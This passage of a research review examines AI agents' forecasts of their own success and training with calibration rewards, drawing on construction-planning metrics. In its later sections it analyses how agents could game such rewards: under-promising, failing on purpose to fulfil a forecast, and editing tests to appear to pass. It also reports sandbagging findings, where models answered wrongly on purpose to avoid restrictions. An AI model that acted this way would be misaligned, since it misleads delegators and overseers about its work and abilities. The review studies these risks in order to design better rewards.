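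The delegator also needs a way to check whether the trial succeeded. Without one, agreement between runs may serve as a substitute. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) defines an agreement score as the share of runs that produce the most common answer. If eight of ten runs calculate the same invoice total, the score is 0.8. With ten runs per task, the error rate among accepted tasks fell steadily as the minimum score for acceptance rose.

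Measuring agreement between runs requires many runs and isn't clearly better than asking the agent how confident it is at the end of one. In *Last Step Matters*, a measure of how much the answers varied across eight runs had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 for two models on three sets of research questions. The confidence an agent stated at the end of a single run had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.92.

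An agent can also make the same mistake every time. If it misread the currency column in every run, ten runs would produce the same wrong total. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) did find that failed runs resembled each other less than successful ones on customer-service tasks. On one measure of consistency, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs 0.40.

### Records of other tasks

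If nobody has tried a task before, results on other tasks can still help. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used a method from school testing that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance of completing a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of completing one of difficulty 2. A language model rates a new task's description on qualities such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. A formula fitted to earlier tasks then converts the ratings into an estimate of the task's difficulty.

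| Task collection | AUROC from the agent's average success rate | AUROC with the task description added |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The description helped on three of the four collections. A fuller version reached 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified, but it also used the correct solution and the tests, which someone delegating a task usually doesn't have before the work starts.

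These better-looking AUROC figures aren't comparable with the agents' own forecasts in the Kaddour experiment, because Ge and colleagues mixed results from strong and weak agents. Part of the score therefore comes from knowing which agent is strong. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, showed this with a forecast that gave every task the same difficulty. Its AUROC was still 0.72, but it can't help a delegator with one agent decide which tasks to give that agent.

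Krsteski and Meyer measured how well their method ranked tasks by difficulty within each of 17 task collections. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.40 when the method had records from the same collection and 0.23 when it did not. Both correlations are modest, but the predictions used about one twenty-fifth as many tokens as ten trial runs per task would. The errors can also be informative, since repeated failure on a task predicted to be easy may mean that something in its environment makes it infeasible.

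Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison with agents' own forecasts, because one of their collections contains runs by a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. A simple statistical model that used only the request's wording and the software project's name scored an AUROC of 0.62 on new tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex also scored 0.62 when it forecast its own success after reading the code. The tasks differed, but the similar scores raise doubts about how much those forecasts reflect special knowledge of the agent's own abilities.

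People's ratings of difficulty may do better. In the collection with 17 models, the task writers had sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels, which had failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96%. Difficulty level and subject area alone gave an AUROC of 0.83. These tasks were deliberately varied, so ratings would probably separate a delegator's subtasks less well, but rating each subtask as easy, medium or hard and recording the outcome takes little effort.

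### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain information about its chances of success that is missing from its forecast. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict success from the activations. This leaves the language model unchanged, but whoever delegates the task needs access to the activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models.

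*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) applied probes before the model wrote anything. On mathematics questions, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly but 0.64 when it reasoned at length, possibly because the outcome then depends more on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. An agent that works for dozens of steps could be even harder to predict. Much of the probes' information may also be available from the question itself. On programming questions, a probe for the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91, while a method that used only which words the question contained scored 0.86.

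Studies of agents have mostly applied probes after the work begins. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three small open models on terminal, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best probe distinguished successes from failures better than methods that used only the probabilities of the words the model wrote. The highest AUROC was 0.84. Because the probes used activations from the whole run, they can help a delegator decide whether to accept a result but not whether to assign the task.

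In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) found that probes could predict the results of a coding agent's edits up to about 25 steps in advance. The probes may mainly recognize difficult tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used activations from some of the same runs to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, early predictions were close to chance. They estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, and the early-prediction methods they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

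## Can training make an agent's forecasts reliable?

Training can make an agent much better calibrated and somewhat better at picking out the tasks it will complete. The experiments published up to November 2026 used fairly small models, mostly on text games and short questions, and the improvement tends to shrink when the tasks change.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. Usually the reward depends only on completing the task, so an agent that fails gets the same reward whether it forecast a 90% or a 10% chance of success. Researchers can change this by also basing the reward on how well the forecast matched the outcome.

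### Why an honest forecast earns the most

Let c be the probability of success that the agent states, and let Y be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward is one minus the Brier score of that single forecast:

1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, subtracting the average Brier score worked out earlier from one gives an average reward of

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

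For a given chance of success, the agent's forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The table shows this for a task with a true 30% chance of success. The last column shows the effect of using the plain distance between c and Y in the reward instead of its square.

| Stated chance | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Average reward | Average with plain distance |
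|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

If training penalizes the squared distance between an agent's forecast and the outcome (100% for success, 0% for failure), an agent with a 30% chance of completing a task earns the most reward on average by forecasting 30%. If the penalty is the plain distance, the agent does best by forecasting 0% for every task it is more likely to fail than complete, and 100% for the others.

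The training program has no access to p, the agent's true chance of success, only to the outcome of each attempt. A success pushes the forecast toward 100% and a failure pushes it toward 0%. These effects balance at p only over many similar attempts, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee good forecasts in practice.

### Calibration rewards for single answers

Researchers first tried this on questions with one answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong and then state its confidence. The model earned one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its confidence. It needs the point for correctness because a model rewarded only for its forecast could answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement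 learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the calibration reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, so the model's confidence was also somewhat better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

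The model gives that confidence after answering, when it can look back at its reasoning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, also asked for a forecast before the reasoning began. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics questions. They scored the early forecast against the share of all attempts at the question that succeeded, because the attempts are still identical at that point. On average, this favours the same forecast as scoring against single outcomes, but with less noise.

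The early forecast proved hard to train. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt opens with the same forecast, all of them get the same forecast reward, and the model learns nothing about forecasting from the comparison. In early trials, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only the early forecast for the first 400 of the 500 training steps with the smaller model and the first 100 with the larger one.

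The headline results cover the confidence the models stated after answering, where AUROC was about 0.80 for both. Better evidence about early forecasts comes from a comparison method in which the models stated their confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the smaller model had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.68. The larger model's calibration error was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51. It had apparently learned its average success rate and almost nothing about which questions it would get right.

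### Scoring every step of an agent's work

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, applies calibration rewards to whole tasks. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B separately in three simulated environments, ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). At each step the agent writes its next action and then its estimate of the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Training scores each forecast against the final outcome, because many routes can lead to success and it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

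In the live training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks per round, for 120 rounds. Suppose two of the six attempts at a task succeed. All six face the same situation at the first step, so the best single forecast is about 33%, which gives an average Brier reward of 0.78. A forecast of 90% gives 0.46. If the agent later wastes half its steps searching the wrong room, its chance of success has fallen, and a lower forecast gets a higher average reward.

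Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs, one for each game, without letting it act. The next table gives AUROC across all steps of new recorded runs. It also shows how well a simple formula predicted success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length alone | Trained forecasts, adjusted for step number and length |
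|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, the simple formula predicted success better than the trained agent. Successful attempts tend to end early, so most late steps come from failed attempts. An agent can therefore get a high AUROC just by becoming less confident as an attempt goes on. The last column shows that training also taught the agent something else, since the same adjustment leaves the untrained agent at 0.48 to 0.53. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

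Almost any calibration reward had this effect. On WebShop, six such rewards gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a calibration reward. One of the six was the plain-distance reward, which favours forecasts that differ from the agent's actual estimate. AUROC doesn't detect this flaw because it measures only the order of the forecasts.

On the live ALFWorld agent, four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing task success. Most of that improvement came from the agent learning to give lower forecasts. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05, but always forecasting the success rate would also score about 0.05. A delegator could use past results to make the same correction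 without training the agent.

Over the first three steps, the forecasts scored between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly better than the constant baseline forecast, which scored about 0.16.

### Recognising a hard task or a failing attempt

An agent can predict failure because the task is too hard for it or because this attempt is going badly. Hathidara separates these reasons by also comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The table gives AUROC on ALFWorld, with the range for the four rewards.

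| Attempts compared | Forecasts used | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any task | First step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| At any task | First three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| At the same task | First step | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| At the same task | First three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

At its first step, the trained agent could already predict to some extent which tasks it would fail. It gives this forecast after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so the forecast is almost pre-execution. The untrained agent's forecasts at that point were not useful. In a check where Hathidara always took the untrained agent's most likely output, it forecast exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. Training without a calibration reward left the first-step AUROC at 0.57, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

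The trained agent was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It did no better than chance at the first step, and it was not clearly better than the untrained agent over the first three steps.

For a commitment, recognising hard tasks matters more than judging an attempt, because the delegator asks before any attempt exists whether this agent usually completes tasks like copying the invoices or rebuilding the reports. Judging an attempt becomes important once the work is under way, when the agent may need to start again or withdraw its promise. An agent that can only recognise hard tasks can choose its promises sensibly but may give little warning before it breaks one.

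The improvement is still modest. About 20% of attempts at ALFWorld tasks succeeded. If forecasts for successful and failed attempts follow bell curves of equal width, the half of attempts with the highest forecasts would succeed 29% of the time at the trained agent's AUROC of 0.70, compared with 23% at the untrained agent's 0.56.

Training gave no advantage if the delegator could wait for three steps, because the untrained agent could already rank the tasks well once it had seen a few responses from the game. Hathidara calculated that if the agent attempted only the half of the tasks on which its average early confidence was highest, it would succeed on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. Where the first steps are harmless, letting an agent take a few of them before it forecasts may therefore work as well as training it to forecast. In the billing example, however, the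 first step of the payment switch may already cause damage.

Results from the other live experiments are less clear. In TextWorld, training appeared to help the agent predict at the first step which attempts at the same task would succeed, but over the first three steps every version stayed close to chance. Hathidara could not establish that the calibration reward caused the first-step gain. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which may be luck. On WebShop, the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to judge their forecasts.

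### When forecasts become too extreme

A delegator who can accept few failures needs fine distinctions among the agent's most confident forecasts. Suppose an agent gives itself a 100% chance of success on each of forty subtasks and fails four of them. Someone who tolerates a 5% failure rate can't use any of those forecasts, because 10% of the subtasks fail and the forecasts don't show which ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that scoring each answer separately causes this problem by pushing confidence towards 0% and 100%.

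A method published in November scores answers to many questions together. It sorts the answers by confidence and finds the cut-off that accepts as many as possible while keeping errors within a chosen limit. The model earns a reward for correct answers above the cut-off and for wrong answers below it. Further rewards encourage it to use a variety of confidence values instead of repeating 0.8 and 0.9.

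The share of mathematics answers that a user could accept with at most 5% errors rose from 0.8%, with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, to 42.4%, while accuracy stayed at 73.1%. This measure exaggerates the difference, because a model may score zero if its most confident group of answers has 6% errors but score high if that group has 5%. The error rate averaged over all possible cut-offs fell from 19.3% to 12.5%, which is a smaller but still substantial improvement.

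This doesn't contradict the derivation of the Brier reward. If a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, it gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. But training may not reach that optimum, and a model that has learned its training questions well can get high rewards for extreme confidence that isn't justified on new ones.

Hathidara tried to prevent extreme forecasts in several of the live runs by adding a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest when the forecast c is 50%. Combined with the ordinary Brier reward, this bonus rewards an agent for stating a forecast slightly closer to 50% than its true chance of success. An agent with a true chance of 90% gets the highest expected reward by stating 79%, and one with a true chance of 10% by stating 21%. A delegator can correct this shift afterwards because the order of the forecasts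 stays the same.

### Rewarding the choice to decline

Training can also target the decision to attempt a task instead of the forecast probability of success. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate score, d, for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know", undoing its changes or handing over the task. If the model's probability of success is p, attempting the task earns p points on average, so the fallback scores higher on average whenever p is below d. For the payment switch, with its threshold of 75%, d would be 0.75.

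Standard training methods handled this reward badly. In a maze where a safe square was easy to reach, one of them made the agent always retreat whenever d was 0.3 or more and almost never retreat when d was 0.1. An agent that nearly always retreats has hardly any successes to learn from, so it gets stuck. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − d) log P(success) + d log P(no error)

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the agent always has a strong reason to keep trying.

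They trained small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With d at 0.8, the share of wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model's choices still aren't dependable enough for a high threshold. If 79.1% of answers were wrong, at most 20.9% were right, so at most 17.8% were right after the drop. This means at most two-thirds of the answers the model chose to give were right. The model also chose whether to answer while reasoning about the problem, so these results are better evidence about giving up partway through than about declining before the start.

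### Training an agent to ask about blockers

A similar approach can teach an agent to ask about blockers. Trinh and colleagues (April 2026) trained one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks from HiL-Bench, their collection of blocked tasks. They kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task it also earned the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks six questions and finds three blockers receives

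3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.35

An agent that never asks a question receives a reward of zero, and one that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers receives −2.6, so the reward discourages asking the delegator too many questions.

These values still encourage the agent to ask quite freely. With four blockers, a useful question earns 0.3 plus 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total. Asking therefore raises the agent's expected score whenever the chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A delegator whose time is valuable would want a larger penalty for questions that aren't useful. With a penalty of 0.55, the agent would gain by asking only when the question was more likely than not to be useful.

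On the test tasks, both copies found more blockers and asked fewer irrelevant questions. They also completed more tasks, although training did not reward completion. One copy was trained on database tasks and the other on coding tasks. Each improved on both kinds, but more on the kind it was trained on.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, because database queries and software projects typically have quite different gaps. But the same annotation process produced both kinds of blocker, and the same language model judged the questions, so the agent may partly have learned what this particular judge accepts. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so completing one more raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

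Because every task in the experiment had blockers, a trained agent might keep looking for gaps even when a request is complete. The agent also asked its questions while working, so the experiment doesn't show that training helps it list the blockers before it commits to a task. A direct test would include tasks without blockers and require the agent to ask all its questions before it changes anything.

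### Do trained forecasts survive new tasks?

When a model is trained to state its confidence in single answers, that confidence is usually less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones often declines less. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model are for the confidence it stated after answering.

| Model and training questions | Test questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
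|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| | Six other collections | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| | Five other collections | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| | GPQA (difficult science) | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.40 | 0.67 |

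Training still helped on new questions. On the six other collections, the untrained Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.40, and the one trained only for correct answers had 0.46. But a trained model can still badly misjudge unfamiliar work. The Cohere model answered 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its calibration error implies an average confidence of roughly 45%.

The method of Rodriguez and Rohrbach also carried over in part to kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. When a model was trained with it on HotpotQA, a user could accept 23.6% of the model's answers to other kinds of questions at a 5% error limit, compared with 12.3% when the model was trained with the reward that scores each answer separately.

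Predictors that read a model's activations have similar limits. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained such predictors for five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The predictors read the activations before the model solves a question and learn to match confidence estimates made after it has answered. They achieved much of the improvement in calibration that comes from estimating after the answer, and they worked on new collections of questions in the same field. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that related predictors also worked fairly well on new questions within a field, especially mathematics, but did not consistently carry over from factual questions to mathematics.

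Agents' forecasts of whole tasks have had a weaker test, because Hathidara trained a separate agent in each environment and did not try any of them in another. An agent that has learned to expect failure in ALFWorld might forecast a 15% chance of success on office tasks that it completes 70% of the time. Its ranking of those tasks could still be useful, so a delegator should collect results on the new work and use them to correct the forecasts before relying on them.

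### Do they survive further training?

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned a skill. None of these experiments taught a model to forecast and then trained it further for task success alone, so nobody knows how long the forecasting skill would last.

The closest evidence suggests that later training can make forecasts less reliable. Finlay and colleagues took models that could state a confidence but had not learned to calibrate it, and trained them on correct answers alone. Accuracy rose, but AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the larger one. Well-trained forecasts might hold up better than these untrained ones, but it would be wise for developers to keep rewarding forecasts throughout later training.

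Even a forecast that didn't change could become wrong as training improved the agent. Hathidara's agent completed 15% of its tasks at the start of its training in TextWorld and 26% by the end, so a forecast that was right at first would have become too low.

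## What goes wrong when agents are rewarded for keeping commitments?

An agent that earns a reward for keeping its promises can raise its score by promising less. Construction planners have long experience with this problem. If the reward also depends on accurate forecasts, the agent may do best by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose, because it controls the outcome it forecasts.

Suppose that four of the ten billing subtasks have a 98% chance of success and the other six have a 60% chance.

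| What the agent promises | Expected completions | Expected PPC |
|---|---|---|
| The four safest subtasks | 3.9 | 98% |
| All ten | 7.5 | 75% |

An agent rewarded for its percent plan complete (PPC) would promise at most four subtasks. Promising only one also gives an expected PPC of 98%, so the agent gains nothing by promising a second.

Promising only four subtasks may still be the right decision. If the six uncertain subtasks had the same stakes as comparing row counts ($100 gained or $25 lost), each would be worth $50 on average, and declining all six would cost the delegator $300. With the stakes of the payment switch ($500 gained or $1,500 lost), each would lose $300 on average, so declining all six would save $1,800. PPC is 98% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a careful agent from one that avoids work.

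### How crews can raise PPC without finishing more

Some practitioners treat a very high PPC as suspicious. Irby's rule of thumb, in *Higher Scores Aren't Always Better*, is that a score in the mid to high 90s probably comes from under-promising or misreporting. That rule would have been wrong about the Zeneca retrofit, which had four weeks at 100% after unusually strict screening.

Ballard and Tommelein set the PPC target at 100%. They acknowledge the worry that this encourages under-promising, but reply that any goal does. Their main remedy, which Ballard also suggests against generous marking, is to persuade teams, with some help from supervisors, that PPC measures the planning system. They also advise a team that approaches 100% to take on more work relative to its capacity and to plan by the half day instead of the day. A crew that had been promising too little would then find it harder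 to keep a perfect score.

People may also promise too little unintentionally, after an embarrassing failure. In *Percent Planned Complete* (Bhaidani, Rybkowski and colleagues, 2016), 92 participants, mainly students, played a game in which they built pyramids from marshmallows and sticks in three two-minute rounds. Before each round, the players acting as subcontractors said how many they would build. Median PPC, the percentage of promised pyramids that were built, rose from 80% in the first round to 100% in the second. Extra pyramids counted, so PPC could exceed 100%, and it averaged 106% in the second round, with a maximum of 175%.

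Bhaidani and colleagues conclude that players overestimated their capacity at first and then underestimated it. Practice may also have made them faster, and some pushed themselves to beat their own promises. By the third round, every score was between 75% and 125%. Low promises earned no reward, so the game is better evidence that people adjust to feedback than that they manipulate a score.

Foremen sometimes choose the wrong tasks for reasons unrelated to PPC. Ballard and Tommelein report research showing that crews don't always put critical tasks first. A foreman may pick easier work to make the crew's productivity look good, or work that earns more credit towards reported progress. Easy tasks would probably raise PPC too. But a foreman may not know which tasks are critical, so a plan full of easy work doesn't prove manipulation.

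A crew can also protect its score by asking for more time than it needs. Koskela, Stratton and Koskenvesa (2010) explain in *Last Planner and Critical Chain in Construction Management* that estimates tend to grow when people must commit to finishing an uncertain task within a fixed time. A foreman who promises Friday for a job that usually finishes on Wednesday will nearly always keep the promise, but the next crew may wait two days unnecessarily.

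Critical Chain, the other planning method in the comparison, replaces these private reserves with a shared one. It halves each estimate and adds a shared reserve equal to half of the shortened total. Three ten-day tasks in a row would become 15 days of work and 7.5 days of reserve, or 22.5 days instead of 30. The shared reserve can be smaller than the private ones combined because the three tasks are unlikely to all run late.

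Ballard and Tommelein's approach is to discuss tasks that finish much too early and consider shortening similar ones in future. That works only if crews report early finishes instead of slowing down to fill the time.

A loose definition of "complete" can also make broken commitments look kept. *Aligning Near and Long Term Planning for LPS Implementations* (Emdanat and Azambuja, 2016) examines planning software that counts a task lasting several weeks as on track if the team's latest estimate of the remaining work still fits the promised date. This is practical for long tasks, but an optimistic estimate can hide a broken commitment for weeks. An AI agent can hide one more directly, by editing a failing test so that its work appears to pass.

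### Fear, blame and silence

Managers who use PPC to punish people give them a reason to hide problems. For *Challenges of Performance Measurement in Lean Construction and the Last Planner System®*, Bygballe, Sand-Holm and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people, most of them at one Norwegian contractor. One interviewee considered the numbers "very useful" for sanctioning subcontractors. A project manager at the contractor hid the numbers because some "could be harmful", and discussed possible improvements with the team instead.

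Bygballe and colleagues also cite a warning from Andy Neely, a performance measurement researcher, that people who fear bad results may supply inaccurate or manipulated data. Their interviews show why people might do this, but the paper doesn't report any falsified figures. Muñoz and Cleary recommend reading PPC alongside a survey of the team's health, which might reveal fear not visible in the percentage alone.

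Another reason some foremen keep quiet is that nobody acts on what they say. Leicht's *When The Last Planner System® Goes Wrong* lists common complaints from trade foremen, including planning meetings where they can't refuse an unrealistic task and others where they repeatedly raise the same obstacle but nobody takes responsibility for removing it. Telling an agent to report blockers could fail for the same reason if the delegator sends the task back unchanged.

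Blame is especially likely to discourage promises when the performer could not control the cause of the failure. In *What Does a Commitment to a Plan Mean?*, Skaar, Bølviken and colleagues (2023) traced missed tasks to their causes and often found events that the workers could not influence, even though the tasks had passed the soundness check. They suggest separating what the performer can promise from what nobody can, and measuring PPC over days or half days so that there is less time for something to go wrong.

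The billing agent, for example, could promise to copy the invoices provided that the old server stays available. If the server fails, that should not count against the agent's judgment in the record. However, excusing failures that have outside causes gives the agent a reason to find such causes. At one meeting that Bygballe and colleagues observed, a trade blamed the weather for its unfinished work, while others said it should have expected snow and covered the area. Someone other than the performer therefore needs to check the reason.

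Construction research gives good reasons to expect manipulation and describes several ways to do it, but none of these works measures how often crews under-promise on purpose.

### Counting the work that nobody promised

In *The New LPS® Metrics*, Christian and Pereira (2020) drew on interviews and earlier papers and found that the most commonly cited problem with the Last Planner System was the weak connection between weekly plans and long-term milestones. Koskela and colleagues had also noted this gap in 2010. The newer measures address it by comparing promises with the work the schedule requires.

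Emdanat and Azambuja combine commitment level with a second measure, the share of the promised required tasks that the team completed or kept on track. If all the tasks are short enough to finish within the period, multiplying the two gives

(required tasks promised / required tasks) × (required tasks completed / required tasks promised) = required tasks completed / required tasks

The number of promises cancels out, so an agent can't raise this figure by promising fewer tasks. If the schedule requires all ten billing subtasks, promising the four safest gives 40% × 98%, or about 39%. Promising all ten gives 100% × 75%, or 75%. Its weakness is the opposite of PPC's, because it rewards an agent for attempting every required task, even those where failure would do great damage. It also counts infeasible tasks against the agent.

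Emdanat and Azambuja studied records of between 2,000 and more than 60,000 activities. Teams that kept re-planning to maintain PPC and both newer measures appeared to stay closer to their milestones, typically within five days. The two older lookahead measures, tasks anticipated and tasks made ready, did not correlate positively with reaching milestones. These findings are preliminary, and the researchers call for a larger sample. Emdanat was also affiliated with the software that supplied the records.

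They also describe how a team could still look good while falling behind. It promises most of the required work, completes less of it, and keeps moving its target dates to make up for lost time. They therefore track milestone variance, the number of days between a milestone's required date and its forecast date, and record every change to the target. A delegator who lets an agent revise its deadlines would need a similar record.

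*Advanced Metrics for Construction Planning* applies related measures to two projects in the United States and attributes their delays partly to poor commitment to critical tasks. *Sharpening the Focus on Flow During Weekly Planning Conversations* proposes "Mutual PPC", which identifies tasks where one person has promised to do the work and another has promised to use the result. This would expose easy tasks that nobody is waiting for.

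But more measures don't always give a better picture. Samad, Hamzeh and Emdanat (2017) found that many of the planning metrics in the literature were used inconsistently, didn't correlate with project performance or took too long to collect. A delegator could start by recording which of an agent's subtasks were required, promised and completed, which is enough to calculate both PPC and commitment level.

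### Failing on purpose to make a forecast come true

An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can predict that it will fail a task and then fail on purpose, just as a foreman who predicts that the crew won't finish the walls can make sure of it by sending everyone home. Unlike the foreman, the agent may lose nothing by failing.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task, plus w times the Brier reward for its forecast. The weight w determines how much accuracy counts compared with success. Whatever the agent's true chance of success, p, an honest forecast earns the most, and the average reward is then

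p + w(1 − p + p²)

If the agent instead fails on purpose and forecasts 0%, its forecast is perfect and it earns exactly w. The average advantage of making a real attempt is therefore

(1 − w)p + wp²

| Chance of success with a real attempt | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

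When w is at most 1, a real attempt earns more than deliberate failure, and a half-hearted attempt earns less than a full one, because the average reward rises with the chance of success, p. When w is above 1, deliberate failure earns more on every task where p is below 1 − 1/w, which is 50% for w = 2 and 75% for w = 4. For example, when w = 2 and p is 40%, the agent earns an average of 1.92 by making a real attempt and 2 by failing on purpose, because the uncertainty of a real attempt lowers the reward for forecast accuracy by more than the chance of success adds.

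Training might not lead an agent to this strategy even when it would earn more reward. With w = 2, an agent with a 40% chance of success loses reward if it tries slightly less hard, and gains only if it gives up almost entirely. Trying slightly less hard increases reward only when the chance is already below 25%. But agents can learn to give up entirely, as one did in Arora and colleagues' maze.

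Even w = 1 gives the agent little reason to attempt hard tasks. Suppose training also deducts 0.05 for the time and tokens that an attempt uses. With w = 1, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying on any task with less than about a 22% chance of success, compared with 9% for w = 0.5 and 5% for w = 0. The delegator may be happy for the agent to skip such tasks, but would want it to decline them openly instead of pretending to try.

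The safe limit also depends on how much the agent earns for completing the task. If a minor subtask earns only half a point, the limit falls to w = 0.5. With w = 1, the agent would do better to fail the subtask on purpose whenever its chance of success was below 50%. A developer who uses the same w for all tasks should therefore base it on the least valuable one.

Published calibration rewards are just within the limit. Damani and colleagues' reward for single answers is equivalent to w = 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also gives success and the Brier reward equal weight in its live training. Its small bonus for forecasts near 50% happens to discourage deliberate failure, because an agent that fails on purpose with a forecast near zero gives up most of the bonus. On a task with a 10% chance of success, the bonus raises the advantage of a real attempt from 0.01 to about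 0.04. The rewards in that study did not reduce task success, which fits the calculation.

One of the study's variants could reward failure more than success on easier tasks. It weights attempts so that the successes in each group count as much in total towards calibration as the failures. If five of six attempts succeed, the one failure gets a weight of 3 and each success gets 0.6. Applied directly to the Brier reward, these weights would give 3 for a perfectly forecast failure but only 1.6 for a perfectly forecast success. The experiment was a poor test of this risk because only about 20% of attempts in ALFWorld succeeded, so most groups would have had more failures than successes.

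### Do models understate what they can do?

Models can hide abilities. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes answered test questions wrongly on purpose when a high score would have led to restrictions on the model. Later that year, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere reported that investigators could not reliably distinguish models that hid an ability from models that lacked it.

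These were deliberate tests, so they don't show how often agents hold back in ordinary work. In the studies of forecasts described earlier, every model overestimated its success on average, so overconfidence is the more pressing problem for most delegators today. But training that rewards caution too strongly could replace it with understatement, which is harder to detect because a declined task normally leaves no result to compare with the forecast.

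### Rewards that are harder to exploit

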